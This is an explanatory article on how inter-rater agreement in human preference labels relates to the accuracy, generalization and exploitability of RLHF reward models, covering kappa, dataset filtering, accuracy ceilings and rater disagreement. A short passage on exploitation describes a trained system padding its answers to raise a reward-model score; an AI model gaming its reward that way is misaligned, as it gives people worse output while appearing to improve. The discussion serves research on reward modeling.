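# Inter-rater agreement as a predictor of how well a preference can be learned

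## Preference labels, reward models and measures of agreement

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who independently judge the same items reach the same judgement. Researchers in medicine, linguistics and the social sciences have long used it to check whether a set of labels is fit for use. It matters in AI because developers train many systems partly on human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs of an AI system, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

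Raters, the people who compare outputs, often disagree about which output is better, and they disagree more about some kinds of output than about others. Suppose they agree on 90% of comparisons of one kind and on 65% of another. Whether a developer should expect a better reward model for the first kind depends on what "better" means and on where the 90% and the 65% came from.

### Collecting comparisons

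Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same task and a judgement of which is better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a graded comparison as the most common format. A five-point version runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". A scale with an even number of points, such as the eight-point one in Anthropic's early work, has no option for a tie. Developers often discard the gradation before training and keep only the winner. Both outputs may be wrong, in which case the label records which one the rater found less wrong.

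Some projects ask for rankings instead. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, which are far from independent because one person produced them all in one sitting. When the team shuffled these pairs into the general pool, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from a prompt together.

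For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia asked three to five raters to compare each pair of responses on a six-point scale from −3 to 3, with no zero. Raters could also mark both responses invalid. The researchers left out ties to keep raters from staying neutral. That is sensible, but it lowers agreement, because a rater who finds two responses equally good has to pick one, and the next rater may well pick the other.

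### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. In practice, a language model with one extra linear layer on top takes the prompt and the response and outputs the score. Developers fit this model by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimizing the average of −log logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory,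 describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

Disagreement matters in training because of the slope of this loss. For each pair, the slope with respect to the score gap has a size of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. The size is 0.05 for a label the model gave a probability of 95%, and 0.9 for a label it gave only 10%. Dissenting labels therefore each have the largest effect on the score gap, whether the dissenter made a mistake or meant it.

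The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the result. This means a score of 4 on one prompt can't be compared with a score of 2 on another. For many purposes, even the size of the difference is unnecessary. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank outputs correctly, and that ordinary classifiers can also learn to do this.

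Suppose 100 raters compare the same two outputs and 70 choose A. The reward gap that best fits their labels is ln(70/30), about 0.85. The model represents disagreement only through this gap, so 0.85 could mean that all the raters find the outputs close and waver, or that 70 firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B. These cases have different consequences for training. Often the training data doesn't include the split at all. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as standard to reduce several raters' labels to the majority choice first. The 70–30 pair is then treated as if every rater chose A, and the likelihood keeps rising as the gap widens. Only the other pairs and the limited length of training limit how wide it gets.

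### Accuracy, generalization and exploitation

Agreement might predict three separate things about a reward model.

Accuracy is the share of new comparisons on which the model gives the higher score to the output that people preferred. Single-label accuracy counts matches with one rater's label, while majority accuracy counts matches with the choice of most raters. Disagreement among raters limits the single-label accuracy that any model can reach, but a model can score noticeably higher on majority accuracy.

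Generalization is how well that accuracy carries over to raters, tasks and outputs unlike those in the training data. A model can accurately predict the preferences of the 40 contractors who labeled its training data and still predict a different group's preferences poorly.

Exploitation, also called reward hacking or overoptimization, happens when a system in training raises its reward-model score without producing anything that people would judge better. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues guarded against it by penalizing outputs that differed too much from those of the starting model.

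A reward model can predict raters' preferences accurately and still be exploited by a system trained against it. For example, raters might all lean towards longer answers without quite noticing. They would often agree with one another, and a reward model would easily learn their habit and score well on new comparisons from the same people. A system trained against that model would then learn to pad its answers. High agreement would correctly predict the model's accuracy but not its exploitation, because a bias that raters share raises agreement. Evidence that agreement predicts accuracy therefore doesn't show that it predicts whether a reward model can be exploited.

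### The agreement rate and its corrections

The simplest statistic is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two randomly chosen raters give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% among the raters who produced their training data and 77.3% among raters who produced none of it. An earlier paper on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), reported rates from about 65% to about 85%, depending on the raters' skill and the difficulty of the comparison.

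Raw rates mislead when one label dominates. Carletta, in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, made this case to computational linguists in 1996 by imagining coders who ignore the material and label at random. With two equally common categories they agree half the time. If both use one category for 95% of items, they agree 90.5% of the time, and have still learned nothing about the items. The remedy is a chance-corrected statistic, of which Cohen's kappa is the best known:

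kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but at the same frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when agreement is below chance.

Suppose two raters mark answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and each calls 90% of them acceptable. By chance, both would say "acceptable" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and "unacceptable" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. For a kappa of 0.8, they would have to agree on more than 96% of the answers.

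Real data can be more extreme than this. In *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), two people checked 400 test situations and judged, among other things, whether the request in each was natural and answerable. One rejected three situations and the other rejected six. They agreed on 97.75% of the situations, but kappa was −0.010 because they never rejected the same one.

Uneven label frequencies distort kappa less when raters must choose between two outputs. If the interface shuffles which output comes first, neither "first" nor "second" can dominate, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa reduces to 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate. InstructGPT's agreement rates of 72.6% and 77.3% become kappas of 0.45 and 0.55. A slight preference for one position barely changes chance agreement. In the Nvidia comparisons, the second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, and the rest were ties.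 With ties excluded, those proportions would raise chance agreement only to 50.2%.

According to Carletta, content analysts generally regard a kappa above 0.8 as good reliability and one between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. For forced choices, these thresholds correspond to 90% and 83.5% agreement, and both InstructGPT groups fell well short of both. The shortfall is less serious than it sounds, because Krippendorff, the content analyst behind the thresholds, cautioned that the acceptable level depends on what the labels are for. Fitting a model to many thousands of noisy comparisons is a different use from drawing a conclusion from a few hundred coded passages.

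On a graded scale, raters can partly agree, as when one says "slightly better" and the other says "much better" about the same response. Weighted kappa accounts for this by assigning a penalty to each kind of disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed average penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so on a five-point scale a four-step disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-step disagreement. If the scale has no tie option, "A slightly better" is one step from both "B slightly better" and "A much better", so both disagreements get the same penalty. Only the first is about which response wins, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model learns only from the winner. A weighted kappa therefore can't be converted to an agreement rate with the 2A − 1 formula.

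Krippendorff's alpha is also 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it can be used with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with categories, ranks or numerical scales. It estimates chance agreement from all raters' pooled labels instead of each rater's own label frequencies. For forced choices between options shown in random order, alpha is very close to kappa. In *HelpSteer2*, the ratings project behind the Nvidia comparisons, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) preferred weighted kappa to alpha, giving as their reason that few of their roughly 1,000 raters had judged the same items. This reason is slightly puzzling because alpha can handle missing ratings, though the choice probably made little difference to the numbers.

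### How instructions, formats and filters change the figure

Published agreement figures aren't comparable even when corrected for chance, because the way a team collects and cleans its labels can affect agreement as much as the subject matter does.

Changing the instructions alone can raise agreement between raters. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, asked three paid experts whether each AI answer about an image was correct. In pilot rounds, some raters marked answers down over points they couldn't determine from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The team rewrote the instructions to focus raters on major errors and omissions. The share of unanimous correctness judgements rose from 0.61 to 0.75, and the share of comparisons without disagreement from 0.63 to 0.75.

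Agreement surely rose partly because the question got easier, whether or not the raters also improved. "Does this answer contain a major error?" leaves less room for dispute than "is this answer correct?", and a reward model trained on the new labels would learn a somewhat different preference. Unanimity among three raters is also a stricter measure than pairwise agreement. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three possible pairs still agrees, so a unanimity rate of 0.61 corresponds to a pairwise rate of 74%, and 0.75 to 83%. The 0.61 therefore represents slightly higher agreement than InstructGPT's 72.6%, even though it looks lower.

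Agreement also depends on the format of the question. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as brush technique and composition, with five experts assigned to each of three genres. Each expert both scored single paintings from 1 to 5 and compared paintings in pairs. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between the experts' rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. It was higher for the comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality, and the gap tended to be widest on the more subjective qualities.

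Comparisons kept their advantage when Zhao and colleagues equalized the number of judgements. This check was needed because each painting took part in about 24 comparisons per expert and quality but received only one score, so chance errors had more opportunity to average out in the comparisons. The more likely explanation is that people use numerical scales differently, so that one expert's 4 is another's 3, and a comparison removes that source of disagreement. The Nvidia data are consistent with this explanation. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters who compared them directly still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. A domain may therefore look more contentious because researchers collected scores rather than comparisons.

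Filtering has the largest effect of all, and Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, three of which report the same statistic, show how large.

| Labels | Format | Removed beforehand | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, all ratings | Difference between two 1–5 scores | Nothing | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, raw | Direct comparison | Nothing | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, filtered | Direct comparison | Outlying labels; pairs with a wide spread | 0.843 |
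| HelpSteer2-Preference, final | Direct comparison | The same, and pairs that average to zero | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, four subsets | Direct comparison | Outlying labels; pairs with a wide spread | 0.857–0.897 |

The 0.389 comes from Zhang and colleagues, who restored the ratings that the published dataset leaves out. Comparing it with 0.878 somewhat overstates the effect of filtering, because the 0.389 is based on subtracting two separate scores and the 0.878 on direct comparison. The fair comparison is within HelpSteer2-Preference, where filtering raises agreement from 0.489 to 0.878 for the same raters' labels.

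This rise came from filtering both labels and pairs. Each pair had three to five labels, of which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three closest together. They dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of the tasks. For instance, labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they would drop that pair. Finally, they dropped the 22% of pairs whose remaining labels averaged about zero.

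Keeping only the closest three labels raises agreement regardless of how reliable the raters are. If five people each choose between two options by tossing a coin, at least three will always match, so the closest three labels are unanimous and kappa on the kept labels is 1. The inflation is milder in the Nvidia data because the scale has six options and many pairs had fewer than five raters. Still, 0.878 measures agreement among the kept labels and is little guide to how often two people from the pool would agree on a new pair.

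Filtering can also hide differences in agreement between domains. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected over 40,000 pairs from specialist raters and reported weighted kappas of 0.896 for general tasks, 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for tasks in languages other than English. Every subset went through the same filter, which discards any pair whose three closest labels span more than two points and so reduces any differences between domains. The similar figures for code and general tasks are therefore weak evidence that people agree equally about both. The lower multilingual figure may reflect how the raters used the scale rather than the domain. Those raters came from a different vendor and gave more answers near the middle of the scale, which reduces the disagreement expected by chance and lowers kappa even if the raters' labels are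 no further apart. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that labels were about as far apart on the multilingual pairs as on the general ones.

The same mechanism may explain why kappa in HelpSteer2 was much lower for coherence than for helpfulness. Clearer guidelines, the removal of unreliable raters and filtering, which together discarded about half of all annotations, raised kappa from 0.465 to 0.791 for helpfulness but only from 0.169 to 0.428 for coherence. It seems unlikely that coherence is so much more a matter of taste. The responses averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, so nearly all of them were coherent, which left little variation for raters to agree on.

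The teams that tried filtering differ on whether it helps the reward model. Wang, Dong and colleagues judged from early trials that high agreement was crucial for training. Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts to filter generally hurt accuracy. Low-confidence labels helped the model less than confident ones, but including them was still better than omitting them, and leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not help.

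## How agreement limits the accuracy a model can reach

When raters choose between two outputs, the highest accuracy a model can reach is never lower than the rate at which the raters agree, and is often much higher. If two people agree on only 73% of comparisons, a model may still be able to match a person's choices more than 73% of the time. For decades, researchers in natural language processing repeated versions of the mistaken claim that this is impossible, usually calling agreement between raters the "upper bound" or "ceiling" on performance.

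### The claim and its counterexamples

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen tried to find the source of the claim that agreement limits the accuracy a model can reach. They searched the literature and commissioned a professional search service to do the same, but neither search found a paper that established the claim. They found six papers that stated it outright, none of which cited a source, though one called it "generally agreed".

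They then looked for systems that had outperformed agreement between raters. They narrowed about 100 papers to six, which together reported 20 such systems. The tasks ranged from recognizing entities in clinical notes to spotting misplaced stress in German spoken by French speakers. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median performance was 0.836. Nearly all the performance figures were F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's positive labels that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds.

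Boguslav and Cohen searched for counterexamples, so the 20 systems they found refute the claim that agreement is an upper limit on performance, but can't be used to estimate how often models exceed it. Across all the systems they collected, median performance was 0.638, well below the median agreement of 0.750.

They also argued that the counterexamples weren't noise, because agreement and performance rose together. The rank correlation was 0.81 among the 20 systems that beat agreement, 0.65 among those that fell short of it, and 0.51 overall. The two higher figures are weaker evidence than they look, because sorting systems by whether they beat agreement creates a correlation by itself. Where agreement is 0.9, for example, only systems that score above 0.9 can be in the first group. If agreement and performance were unrelated and each spread evenly between 0 and 1, both groups would still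 show a correlation of 0.5. The overall figure isn't affected by this sorting, and it suggests that systems tend to perform better on tasks where people agree more, though with a good deal of scatter.

### Bounds for a choice between two outputs

Suppose raters come at random from one population and choose independently between two outputs. Let m be the share of the population that prefers the more popular output of a pair, so that m runs from 1/2 to 1. Two raters agree if both choose the more popular output or both choose the other one. Averaged over pairs, which the symbol E denotes, the agreement rate is

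A = E[m² + (1 − m)²]

A model that sees only the two outputs can't predict which rater will label them. Its best strategy for matching a single rater's label is to always choose the more popular output, which is correct with probability m. Its average accuracy on single labels therefore can't exceed E[m].

This ceiling can't be lower than A. A randomly chosen rater predicts another rater's choice correctly with probability A, and the ideal model does at least as well because it always predicts the majority choice. Algebraically, m² + (1 − m)² is at most m² + m(1 − m), which equals m, because 1 − m is never larger than m.

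There is also a limit on how far the ceiling can rise above A. Rearranging the formula for agreement gives 2A − 1 = E[(2m − 1)²]. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so E[2m − 1] is at most √(2A − 1). Together, the two limits are

A ≤ E[m] ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The ceiling on a model's accuracy equals A, the rate at which two raters agree, when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. For a given A, the ceiling is highest when raters split in the same proportion on every pair. Kappa is 2A − 1 for forced choices, and rescaling the ceiling in the same way gives a value between kappa and its square root.

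| Agreement rate | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 77% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

A domain with 90% agreement is certain to have a higher ceiling than one with 65%, because their ranges of possible ceilings don't overlap. The ranges for 73% and 80% do overlap, so the domain with 73% agreement could have a ceiling of 84% while the one with 80% agreement has a ceiling of 80%. Small differences in agreement therefore don't reliably rank domains by the accuracy an ideal model could reach, and they are even less reliable for ranking them by the accuracy a real model will reach.

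Low agreement does not limit majority accuracy. A model that always picks the output most of the population prefers is correct by this measure on every pair except ties.

### Three domains with 73% agreement

Imagine three domains in which raters agree on 73% of pairs, close to the 72.6% among the people who labeled InstructGPT's training data.

In the first domain, raters compare pairs of summaries in which one is somewhat better. Everyone would prefer the better summary after enough thought, but people skim, and about 16% of choices on any pair are slips. This is random error, meaning disagreement without a pattern. Every pair splits about 84 to 16, so two raters agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). No model can predict who will slip, so the single-label ceiling is 84%. Majority accuracy can still reach 100%, and with enough labels a model can learn to pick the better summary. In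 practice, the majority is taken from a small panel instead of the whole population, and it is sometimes wrong. A model that always picked the better summary would match the majority of a three-person panel 93% of the time and of a five-person panel 97% of the time.

In the second domain, raters compare chatbot replies that often differ by only a word or two. On 46% of pairs, one reply contains an obvious blunder and everyone rejects it. On the other 54%, raters split evenly. Agreement is therefore 46% plus half of 54%, or 73%. The ceiling on the model's accuracy is also 73%, because it can do no better than chance on the evenly split pairs. A bigger panel doesn't help, since an evenly split pair has no majority. The low ceiling may not matter much if people split because the two replies are equally good, since a reward model that picks the "wrong" one then does no harm.

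In the third domain, every pair contains a terse answer and a chatty one. The same 84% of people always prefer the terse answer, and the other 16% always prefer the chatty one. The splits are the same as for the summaries, so a model that receives only the answers has the same 84% ceiling. Because the disagreement is systematic, a model that also receives the rater's group can reach 100%, which is the idea behind reward models that use rater identity.

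The agreement rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these domains. Showing raters the same pairs again would help, because it measures how often each rater repeats their own choice. People with a settled taste for terse or chatty answers would always do so, while the people who skim summaries would do so only 73% of the time.

### Simulated raters

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the claim on simulated raters, whose labeling probabilities they could set exactly. Each item was a single number x, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each of two raters labeled it positive with probability logistic(x), which is 50% for an item at 0 and 88% for an item at 2. The raters labeled different halves of 1,000 training items, and both labeled the same 100 test items. The researchers fitted a logistic regression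 to the training labels and repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

The raters agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.16, and the model agreed with them at about 0.35. When raters agree at 0.16, the highest kappa a model can reach with them is between 0.16 and 0.40. For this distribution of x, a direct calculation puts that maximum at about 0.35, so the model had learned nearly everything it could.

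Across the 100 repetitions, agreement between raters correlated with the model's performance at 0.48. Richie and colleagues concluded that agreement predicts performance even though it doesn't cap it. That may well be right, but this correlation is poor evidence for it. The raters' reliability was the same in every repetition, and agreement varied only because of chance in the 100 test labels. When a rater happened to make few odd choices, that rater agreed more with both the other rater and the model. The correlation therefore doesn't show what happens when reliability itself differs, which is what a developer choosing between domains needs to know.

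In the second experiment, Richie and colleagues did vary the raters, changing how consistent they were, how far apart their thresholds for a positive label were, and how heavily they relied on a second variable that the model never saw. Some runs also added noise to the model's predictions. The model scored higher than the agreement between raters in 46 of the 54 combinations.

Giving the raters different thresholds widened the model's lead, because the model learned a threshold between the two and so was closer to each rater than the raters were to each other. The model also kept its lead in a combination the researchers considered realistic, with a rater kappa of 0.61, slightly different thresholds and mild reliance on the hidden variable.

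In all eight cases where a model lost, the raters used the hidden variable, and in seven of them the model's predictions were noisy. In the eighth, the model's predictions were consistent, and the raters were highly consistent, shared the same threshold and gave the hidden variable half as much weight as the visible one.

A model can score below the agreement rate when raters use information it doesn't have, because the lower bound assumes that the model sees whatever the raters see. Suppose raters judge answers by looking up the facts, while the reward model receives only the text and can't check it. The raters could agree on every pair while the model did no better than chance. When a model's single-label accuracy is clearly below the agreement rate, the likely causes are missing information, too little data or a poor model, since disagreement among the raters can't explain the gap.

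### A model that matches physicians, and the question of truth

Some models already agree with people more than people agree with each other on judgements much like those used to train AI systems. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, the general-purpose language model they used to grade medical answers in *MeditronFO*, on 29,511 judgements of whether an answer met a given criterion. Two to five physicians had labeled each one. The researchers compared the model's judgements with each physician's label, and each physician's label with those of the other physicians who had judged the same item. The model's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.698, and the physicians' was 0.672.

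The lead is small, although the 95% interval for the model's score, 0.692 to 0.705, excludes the physicians' figure. The lead also doesn't mean that the model can replace other graders without changing the results. On HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians, Gemma-4-31B gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 59.9%. OpenAI had reported 53.0% for the same system at the same reasoning effort, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

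Matching raters well is also different from being right. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) tried to connect the two for tasks with a true answer that nobody can observe. Suppose two raters are each right with probability a, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right. Then both are right at least a² of the time, and they agree whenever both are right, so a can't exceed the square root of the agreement rate. At 73% agreement, each rater is right at most about 85% of the time.

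Xu and colleagues treated a model's accuracy against the raters' combined labels as a lower bound on its accuracy against the true labels. On a two-way test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, the best model matched the combined labels 97.1% of the time, while the stricter of their two estimates put average human accuracy at no more than 96.0%. But with only 1,821 test sentences, they could be only 62% confident that the model was more accurate than the average human. On a five-way version of the test, the best model matched the combined labels 59.1% of the time, which was below both estimates of the upper limit on human accuracy.

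The minimum for the model also assumes that, where the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true answer as to repeat the raters' mistake. Xu and colleagues confirmed this for images of colored shapes, where the task was to name the most common color or shape and the true answer was available. The assumption is much less safe for a reward model, which can learn a bias that raters share, such as a preference for longer answers, and repeat their mistake each time.

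### Ceilings for scores

When raters give scores instead of choosing a winner, classical test theory, the statistics behind exam grading, gives the ceiling on a model's accuracy. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) treats each score as the essay's true score, which is the average that the whole population of raters would give, plus an independent random error. Reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in true scores. If raters are equally reliable, any two raters' scores correlate at ρ, while a perfect prediction of the true score correlates with one rater's scores at √ρ.

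If two raters' scores correlate at ρ = 0.5, a perfect model correlates with either of them at 0.71. Averaging the two raters' scores cancels some of their errors and raises reliability to 2ρ/(1 + ρ), or 0.67. A perfect model's correlation with the average is the square root of that reliability, 0.82.

The same square root appears in the upper bound for forced choices, for a related reason. A model that predicts the share of people who would prefer each output can reach a correlation with their labels as high as the square root of kappa. A model that predicts only which output is preferred usually has a lower maximum correlation, because it discards how close the pair was.

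Uto estimated ceilings for two collections of student essays, ASAP and ELLIPSE, each with two raters per essay. The figures below are quadratic weighted kappas, averaged over ASAP's eight essay prompts and ELLIPSE's six writing traits, such as grammar and cohesion. The third column gives the expected result for a model with as much random error as one human rater. The model results come from slightly different set-ups, so they are only roughly comparable with the other figures.

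| Essays | Two raters with each other | Model as noisy as one rater | Strongest model reported | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.817 | 0.926 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.685 | 0.816 |

Agreement between raters is 0.25 lower for ELLIPSE than for ASAP, but the ceiling on model accuracy is only 0.11 lower and the strongest model's accuracy only 0.13 lower. Agreement therefore correctly predicts which collection has the weaker model, but the difference in agreement is about twice the difference in the models' accuracy.

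Uto cautions that the actual ceiling may be lower if raters share a bias, because averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone makes. That holds for a model that predicts the true score, but a model that also learns the bias may agree with the scores more closely than Uto's ideal model does.

More raters raise the ceiling further, even if each rater is unreliable. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used 140 short speeches, nearly all by learners of English, each scored by about 80 trained raters. On fluency, the average correlation between two raters was 0.39, but the ceiling on correlation with the average of all 80 was 0.99. Uehara combined five simple measures, such as the share of time a speaker was silent, with a fluency score from a language model, without fitting anything to the raters' scores.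 The combined score had a correlation of 0.818 with the raters' average, higher than 81% of the individual raters achieved.

Low agreement doesn't always explain a weak result, however. In the 2026 study *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, people rated how safe streets looked in images, and a single rating had a reliability of only 0.138. With about 7.4 ratings per image, the ceiling on a model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.737. Better raters would have raised that ceiling, but the model's correlation was only 0.262, about 35% of it.

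### Estimating the ceiling from a few raters

For preference pairs, the exact ceiling depends on how m varies from pair to pair, and most datasets have too few labels per pair to measure that variation. Two labels per pair are enough to estimate the agreement rate. A third makes the estimate more precise but doesn't help locate the ceiling between its bounds, because the rate at which three independent raters are unanimous follows directly from the rate at which two agree. A team needs at least four labels per pair to begin to distinguish pairs that all split 84 to 16 from a mixture of unanimous pairs and even splits.

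Treating the share of votes on the larger side of each panel as m overstates the ceiling. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic-design comparisons with five raters per pair, uses the average of this share, 0.741, as a natural upper bound for models. But five raters can't split more evenly than three to two, and even if they all tossed coins, the larger side would hold 69% of the votes on average. If the raters judged independently, an average of 0.741 implies a single-label ceiling between about 59% and 69%.

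Majority accuracy could still exceed 0.741. If every pair in the population split 69 to 31, a perfect model would match the majority of a five-person panel on about 82% of pairs. *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% as suspect, probably the result of leaked test data or faulty labels. It is reasonable to check such scores for errors, but the vote shares alone don't rule out a valid score above 78%.

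In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) measured how much this problem matters in GoEmotions, a set of texts labeled for emotion by an average of 3.41 raters each. If p(y) is the share of the population that would give a text the label y, the lowest error rate a model can reach when predicting one rater's label is 1 minus the largest p(y). For a preference pair, this is 1 − m, where m is the share of the population that holds the majority preference.

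Information theory offers another route to a minimum error rate. Fano's inequality relates a model's error rate e to the entropy H of the raters' labels, which measures in bits how unpredictable they are:

H ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

Here K is the number of possible labels, and h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. With two options, the last term is zero and the inequality gives the same minimum error, 1 − m. With more options, it gives a looser limit than the direct calculation. Fano's inequality therefore doesn't lower the accuracy ceiling for preference pairs, and it requires the same information about how the population splits.

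With seven emotion categories, using the observed shares directly gave a minimum error rate of 25.8%, while an estimator designed for small samples gave 39.1%. The classifier Inoshita tested had an error rate of 38.8%, which left considerable room to improve under the first estimate but none under the second. Depending on the estimator and on how Inoshita corrected for careless labels, the unavoidable share of the classifier's errors ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. Inoshita's most cautious analysis, which also varied the correction's settings and how the raters were grouped, supported only the conclusion that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

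## Random error and systematic disagreement, and their effects on training

Raters can disagree because they make random mistakes or because they want different things. Random error mostly increases the amount of data needed, since mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Systematic disagreement gives the model a pattern to learn, and more labels from the same people only help it learn that pattern better.

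### Why people disagree about chatbot responses

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two collections of preference pairs. Four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, and three to five raters judged each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater strongly preferred one response and at least one other strongly preferred the other.

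The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each collection to draw up a list of ten causes. Three of them then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each collection. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
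| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Underspecified prompts also caused disagreement. One told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, which can reasonably be read in two ways. One response described itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

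Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences rather than from error, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Their definition of disagreement left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, and raters are most likely to be guessing on those pairs. The researchers also inferred the cause of each disagreement from the responses being compared. Raters may disagree about whether a long answer is better than a short one, but a rater who chose the long one might have chosen the short one a week later, and the only way to find out is to ask the same rater again.

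### What repeat judgements add

Suppose one rater chooses output A of a pair with probability p, another chooses it with probability q, and both decide afresh each time. The first rater's self-agreement is p² + (1 − p)², and the second's is q² + (1 − q)². The two agree with each other with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting this from the average of their self-agreement rates leaves

average self-agreement − agreement = (p − q)²

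On average, people therefore can't agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves, and the gap between the two rates measures their lasting differences. If the rates are equal, all of the disagreement is random error. If people agree with themselves 95% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, lasting differences account for 22 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement.

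Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, proposed using the two rates in a similar way. They read low agreement with high self-agreement as a sign of differing perspectives, and low rates of both as a sign of an ambiguous or difficult task, or of careless work. They expected few cases of high agreement with low self-agreement. Under the formula, such cases can occur only if many people change their minds in the same direction between sessions.

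Few researchers collect the data for this comparison. Abercrombie and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, and found 56 papers out of more than 80,000 that reported self-agreement. Over half were about machine translation. Many repeated the question within a single session, when raters may remember their first answer. Two of the studies varied the interval between repeats, and both found that raters were less consistent after longer intervals. Self-agreement measured in a single session therefore makes disagreement between raters look more systematic than it is.

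*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people repeated their own choices, which is rarely measured in reward-model data. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, the system had used stored facts about the participant for only one answer. Ten participants came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

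With 75 comparisons from only ten people, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. This measure also counts a move to "about the same" as a change.

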